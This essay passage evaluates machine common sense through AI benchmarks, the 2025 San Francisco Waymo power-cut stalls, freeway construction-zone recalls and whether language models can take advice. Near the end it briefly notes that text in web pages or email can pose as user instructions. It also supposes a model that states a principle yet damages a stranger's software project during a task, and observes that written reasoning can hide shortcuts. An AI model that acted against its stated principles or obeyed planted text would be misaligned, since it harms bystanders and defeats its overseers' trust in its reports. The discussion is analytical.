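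Tang gave the questions to eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3 per cent right in English. GPT-4o, from 2024, got 39.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 got 70.7, a gain of 31 points in about two years. Extra thinking time added only about three points for either company's model, and lowered scores in some categories. The models did worst on questions like the one about the rental car, averaging 40 per cent, and for three of the 100 questions no model ever gave a correct answer.

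Tang's explanation fits Brachman and Levesque's account well. He argues that the models contain the knowledge that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, but fail to use it when a familiar pattern suggests another answer. However, newer models have greatly narrowed this gap between having knowledge and using it, without anyone adding a separate reasoning program of the kind the book describes.

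The scores call for some caution, partly because Tang chose categories in which models were already known to fail. A score of 80 per cent therefore does not mean that a model gets a fifth of everyday questions wrong. He also had no formal human baseline, and some of the puzzles would fool people too. One category includes the assumption that a surgeon must be a man, the basis of a riddle that many adults fail. Tang reports that each model answered every question ten times, but he also gives a total of 300 answers per model, which works out to three answers per question. The category scores fit three as well. Using three attempts instead of ten makes the models look more consistent, because Tang measured consistency as the share of questions they got right every time.

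Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since, but nobody appears to have published BrainBench scores for them. Given how much GPT models improved between 2024 and early 2026, the best models in late 2026 may score above 80 per cent.

A high score may also be a poor predictor of how a model does on anything except the test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* whether four widely used tests of common sense predict how well models do on eight other tasks that need everyday knowledge, such as recognising an indirect request or working out what someone falsely believes. One of the four was WinoGrande, a much larger successor to the Winograd schemas. They ran 23 models from six families and tested whether the scores helped to predict the results of a family left out of the calculation.

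The scores clearly helped predict performance on two tasks, understanding false beliefs and keeping track of physical changes in a story, and helped somewhat with a third. On the other tasks, they helped by only some measures or not at all. None of the individual correlations was statistically significant after Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, its family and its results on unrelated tests, though 23 models are too few to rule out a real link. WinoGrande scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with performance on false beliefs, but the correlation was only 0.35 for a paraphrased version of the same problems.

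If the tests measured a general ability, rewording them should not have changed the results so much. The study covered only freely downloadable models with up to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and some of its eight tasks had fewer than a hundred items. It gives good reason to distrust claims of common sense based on a model's WinoGrande score, but it is much weaker evidence of how the strongest models would handle the tasks themselves.

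### What a right answer leaves out

All these tests leave out most of what the book means by common sense, which is using knowledge to pursue practical goals. The person who writes a test question has already decided that there is a problem and which facts matter, whereas the car at the stuck light has to work out both and decide when to stop looking for explanations and turn round. In their AAAI paper, Brachman and Levesque list such matters among the main unsolved questions, including how an agent shifts its attention to something more promising and when it gives up on common sense and starts a slower analysis.

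BrainBench comes closest, because many of its questions are about what to do. Even so, its questions give the model all the relevant facts, and the model never has to deal with the consequences of its choice. This can also make a model look less capable than it is. An agent that walked to the rental agency without the car would discover its mistake at the counter and could go back for the car, but a test of single answers doesn't measure the ability to recover from a mistake.

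Right answers also do not show how a model represents what it knows, which is the subject of the knowledge representation hypothesis. Two systems could give identical answers, one by combining symbols and the other through a process nobody could read as a set of statements. To tell them apart, researchers would have to look inside and show that particular structures stand for particular facts and help cause the behaviour. Asking the model to write out its reasoning is not enough. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) question whether the written steps reflect the underlying computation or are a plausible account produced afterwards.

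Scaling could work and the hypothesis could still be true. Kautz mentions research into when a neural network can be understood as reasoning over a graphical model, the family of representations that includes Bayesian networks. If that research succeeds, he writes, a network could itself count as a form of knowledge representation. Brachman and Levesque would then be right that common sense depends on representing knowledge, and Sutton would be right that engineers don't need to supply that knowledge. But this would help the book's case only a little, because a hypothesis loose enough to include whatever a network learns gives engineers little reason to build the system in the book's later chapters.

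### How Brachman and Levesque's view changed

When they finished the book in early 2022, Brachman and Levesque saw no alternative to their hypothesis. ChatGPT came out that November. In his interview with TechTarget, Brachman called it "really quite amazing in some ways" but described a mistake that a ten-year-old would not make. When asked for the gender of the first female president, ChatGPT replied that it could not predict who she would be and so did not know. Brachman called this "not a life-threatening blunder" and was more troubled that nobody could tell when the next mistake would come.

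The later TechTarget feature, published after Cruise recalled its robotaxis in late 2023, describes Brachman and Levesque as "cautiously excited" about language models. The models could find connections in huge amounts of text, which the two could only speculate about when they wrote the book. Levesque's main reservation was that there is "so little understanding" of how the models arrive at particular answers.

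Brachman went further in May 2024, in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense*. He said that Cyc and ChatGPT had both already demonstrated commonsense reasoning in certain limited ways. Asked whether deep neural networks would ever achieve common sense, he said it was "not inconceivable" that a purely neural system could produce the sensible overall behaviour he had in mind. He still expected the networks of the time to need additions for planning and reasoning, perhaps from a different technology, and he found it hard to see how they could take advice.

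He also thought that language models could build knowledge graphs automatically to an extent, but noted concerns about their accuracy. That would make everyday knowledge easier to collect, but it would also mean taking the symbols from the kind of system the book had expected to fall short.

Brachman thus no longer ruled out a future alternative, but his standard was still a system that could combine many small inferences in pursuit of its own goals. Neither he nor Levesque appears to have published a comparable assessment in 2025 or 2026.

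His doubts about networks alone were common among AI researchers at the time. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a survey with 475 responses. About three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. That is much harder to achieve than rerouting a grocery trip, and they answered a year before Tang tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

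## What driverless cars and AI agents have shown in use

Written tests leave out most of what *Machines Like Us* is about, but driverless taxis have to act on public streets every day. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put hundreds of them in much the same position as the car in the book that faces a traffic light stuck on red.

### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 taxis driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of its regulators.

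Unlike the car in the book, Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic signals. They treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. But sometimes a car sends a request to the company's remote staff to confirm that it can safely go, and it waits for an answer. Waymo explained in a statement, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that it had set up these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

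The checks caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began arriving much faster than usual and staff took longer to reply. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and sped up parking the cars or recalling them to their depots.

A queue like this can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. Few cars wait long if 18 requests arrive each minute, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour it contains 150 cars, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Remote help works well for unusual problems that affect one car at a time, but a power cut can cause every car in the area to need help at once.

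According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a report on a city hearing that March, Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority recorded that Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of operators to cars in service.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. In over 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Only 829 cars were in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, although KQED and SFCTA both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count includes cars held up by congestion and other drivers, so not all the stops happened at dark signals. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

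The stops still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed on behalf of the city's emergency services as well as the agency, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold.

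Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems fair about the staffing, and stopping when unsure is usually the safe choice for a single car. But Waymo's remedies suggest that the cars also lacked useful knowledge. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so they ask for help less often.

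This is very close to the book's point that the right response to a faulty light depends on why it is faulty. If only one signal has broken, the next junction is probably fine, but if the power is out, the next signal is probably dark too and remote staff are probably busy. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars worked this out themselves, although between them they had met thousands of dark signals. People now supply the explanation as an explicit fact about the present state of the world, much like an entry in the book's world model, but it only helps with power cuts.

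### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with roadworks in 2026 is better evidence of brittleness, because it continued after the company had tried to fix it. Waymo describes the first cases in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

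Waymo said the failures may have occurred because the software did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The new version was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

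*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a later recall notice reporting that Waymo cars drove into closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other markets. It filed a new recall on 19 November, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries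 from the closed-lane incidents, but at the end of November its only remedy was still to keep the cars off freeways.

Roadworks are much more common than a squirrel with a thimble, but another incident that contributed to the ban was closer to that example in rarity. On Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the motoring journalist Hogan recalls that he didn't know what a rolling roadblock was when he first met one after moving to California. He slowed down and stayed behind anyway, because a police officer swerving about with the lights on "probably isn't looking for a race".

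Hogan had no rule for rolling roadblocks and no experience of them. He relied on general knowledge of what police do and what they want from other drivers, which Brachman and Levesque would call naive psychology. The Waymo car drew on far more driving experience than any person has, but still made the wrong choice. The book predicts this kind of failure, though one video cannot show how often it happens.

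### What the failures reveal about learning

Whether these incidents count against deep learning depends on which parts of the software Waymo trained and which its engineers wrote. Waymo's cars use trained neural networks, but the July 2026 recall report on construction zones does not separate the learned parts from the rest or mention a language model. The incidents therefore can't show whether a system trained on much more general knowledge would have handled them better.

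Some of the relevant behaviour was certainly the work of engineers, such as the four-way-stop rule and the confirmation checks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes another example, which led to a recall over school buses. American drivers have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, but Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again too early. Waymo notes in the report that it had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses.

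Keeping out of a bus's way and staying put while its lights flash are both sensible default rules, but it is hard to know which should take priority when they conflict. The cars that gave too much weight to other hazards and too little to the cones had the same problem. Kautz raised this objection to the book's reasoning algorithms, and it would also apply to a car built to the book's design. Its engineers might find the faulty priority more easily because they could read the rules, but they would still have to decide which rule should take priority in each situation.

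The school-bus fix doesn't seem to have been enough either. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), federal investigators opened an inquiry in November into whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations they were examining happened after Waymo installed it.

### The crash record

At the March hearing, however, Waymo said that its cars had 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. By September, Rivers reports, the company was putting the reduction in serious crashes at 95 per cent. Although these are Waymo's own comparisons, and depend on finding human drivers who cover similar roads in similar conditions, the difference is very large.

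Brachman's rule against releasing autonomous systems that lack common sense could therefore lead to more deaths if regulators applied it to Waymo. If the cars lack common sense and the company's figures are roughly right, keeping them off the road until they acquire it would increase the number of serious crashes in the meantime. Driving expertise, stopping when in doubt and being able to ask a human for help seem to contribute a lot to the cars' safety.

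Brachman could reply that a car that can ask a human for help is not fully autonomous. Remote staff provide some of the common sense that the software lacks, and during the San Francisco outage in December 2025 they could not provide enough. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. Crash statistics also miss some kinds of harm, such as the delay when a car blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes.

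The incident reports have the opposite weakness, because they record failures without the successes needed to calculate a failure rate. Eleven entries into closed lanes in about six weeks would be a far higher rate if Waymo's cars had passed a hundred such closures than if they had passed a hundred thousand. The reports also don't show how often human drivers make the same mistake. Dividing the 1,593 stops in San Francisco by the 7,000 dark signals would be wrong too, since many of the stops had other causes. The city's count of 42 reports, by contrast, is probably too low, because SFMTA warns that its staff put their emergency duties ahead of recording incidents.

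A fair test of the book's proposal would compare these cars with a symbolic system on the same roads, but nobody appears to have run one. The incidents are good evidence that some very capable machines still lack common sense, but without that comparison they give almost no evidence that writing knowledge down as symbols would supply it.

### Taking advice

*Machines Like Us* also makes trust depend on whether a machine can take advice. Brachman doubted in 2023, and again in May 2024, that trained networks could do so. That doubt no longer holds for language models, and it was already hard to justify when he expressed it. If a user tells a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs software) that one of a project's tests often fails for no good reason, the agent will usually take this into account when the test fails. This is much like telling a car that a particular light is quirky,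 and nobody has to write the advice in a formal language first.

The advice normally works only while it is in the text the model is reading, because the network itself does not change. In a new session the next day, the user has to repeat the advice unless the agent has saved it. The book also requires the behaviour to change *correctly*, which includes working out what else follows from the advice and recognising when it no longer applies. Following one plain instruction shows only part of that ability. Still, language models have gone a long way towards meeting the requirement, by a method Brachman did not expect.

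Waymo's cars can be hard to redirect in an emergency. According to SFMTA, firefighters blocked by a car may first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff can't move the car either, the company may release it for a firefighter to move. During a power cut, the city messaged driverless-car companies at 5.32 pm and again at 5.37 pm, telling them to avoid the area around a fire. A Waymo car nevertheless blocked a fire crew heading to the fire, and at 5.53 pm a dispatcher was still on hold trying to have it removed.

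A human driver who heard "stay away from Grant Avenue, there's a fire" would know what to do. In San Francisco, the warning had to go through Waymo before it reached the company's driverless cars. At the hearing in March, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect these warnings directly to its software, but KQED reports that the company's representative could not commit to it.

The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November followed a collision and concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently stopped following the instruction once it could no longer detect the officer. A human driver would assume that an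 officer hidden behind a passing lorry still wanted the traffic to wait. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

A driverless car or AI agent shouldn't accept every instruction. It has to judge who is entitled to give one, and that takes everyday knowledge about people and their motives. Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. An AI agent that reads web pages or email has the same problem, since anyone can write text that looks like an instruction from its user.

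### Reasons that guide behaviour

The book's other requirement is that a machine should have reasons for what it does, and Levesque wanted these to "actually guide the behavior". Language models can give fluent reasons for almost anything, so the hard part is finding out whether those reasons influence what they do.

Suppose a model, when asked, answers that it would be wrong to damage a stranger's software project, but then damages one during a task. It would have the relevant knowledge and could state the right principle, but would not be acting on it.

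A model could behave like this, so its answers about its principles aren't enough to show how it will act. Someone also has to check what it does when it has the chance to break them.

Reading the model's reasoning as it works can be more informative, but it is not fully reliable either, because the written reasoning can omit shortcuts the model took.

Symbolic systems have an advantage here because when a program derives an action from stored rules, the derivation both causes and explains the action. An engineer can also change the behaviour by changing a rule. A language model's answers about its principles and its written reasoning are not guaranteed to show what caused its behaviour. But a system could meet Levesque's standard and still have bad reasons. For example, a car might pull away from a school bus too early because it has a rule against holding up buses. The rule would be a reason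 that guided the car's behaviour, but the car would still endanger the children getting off.
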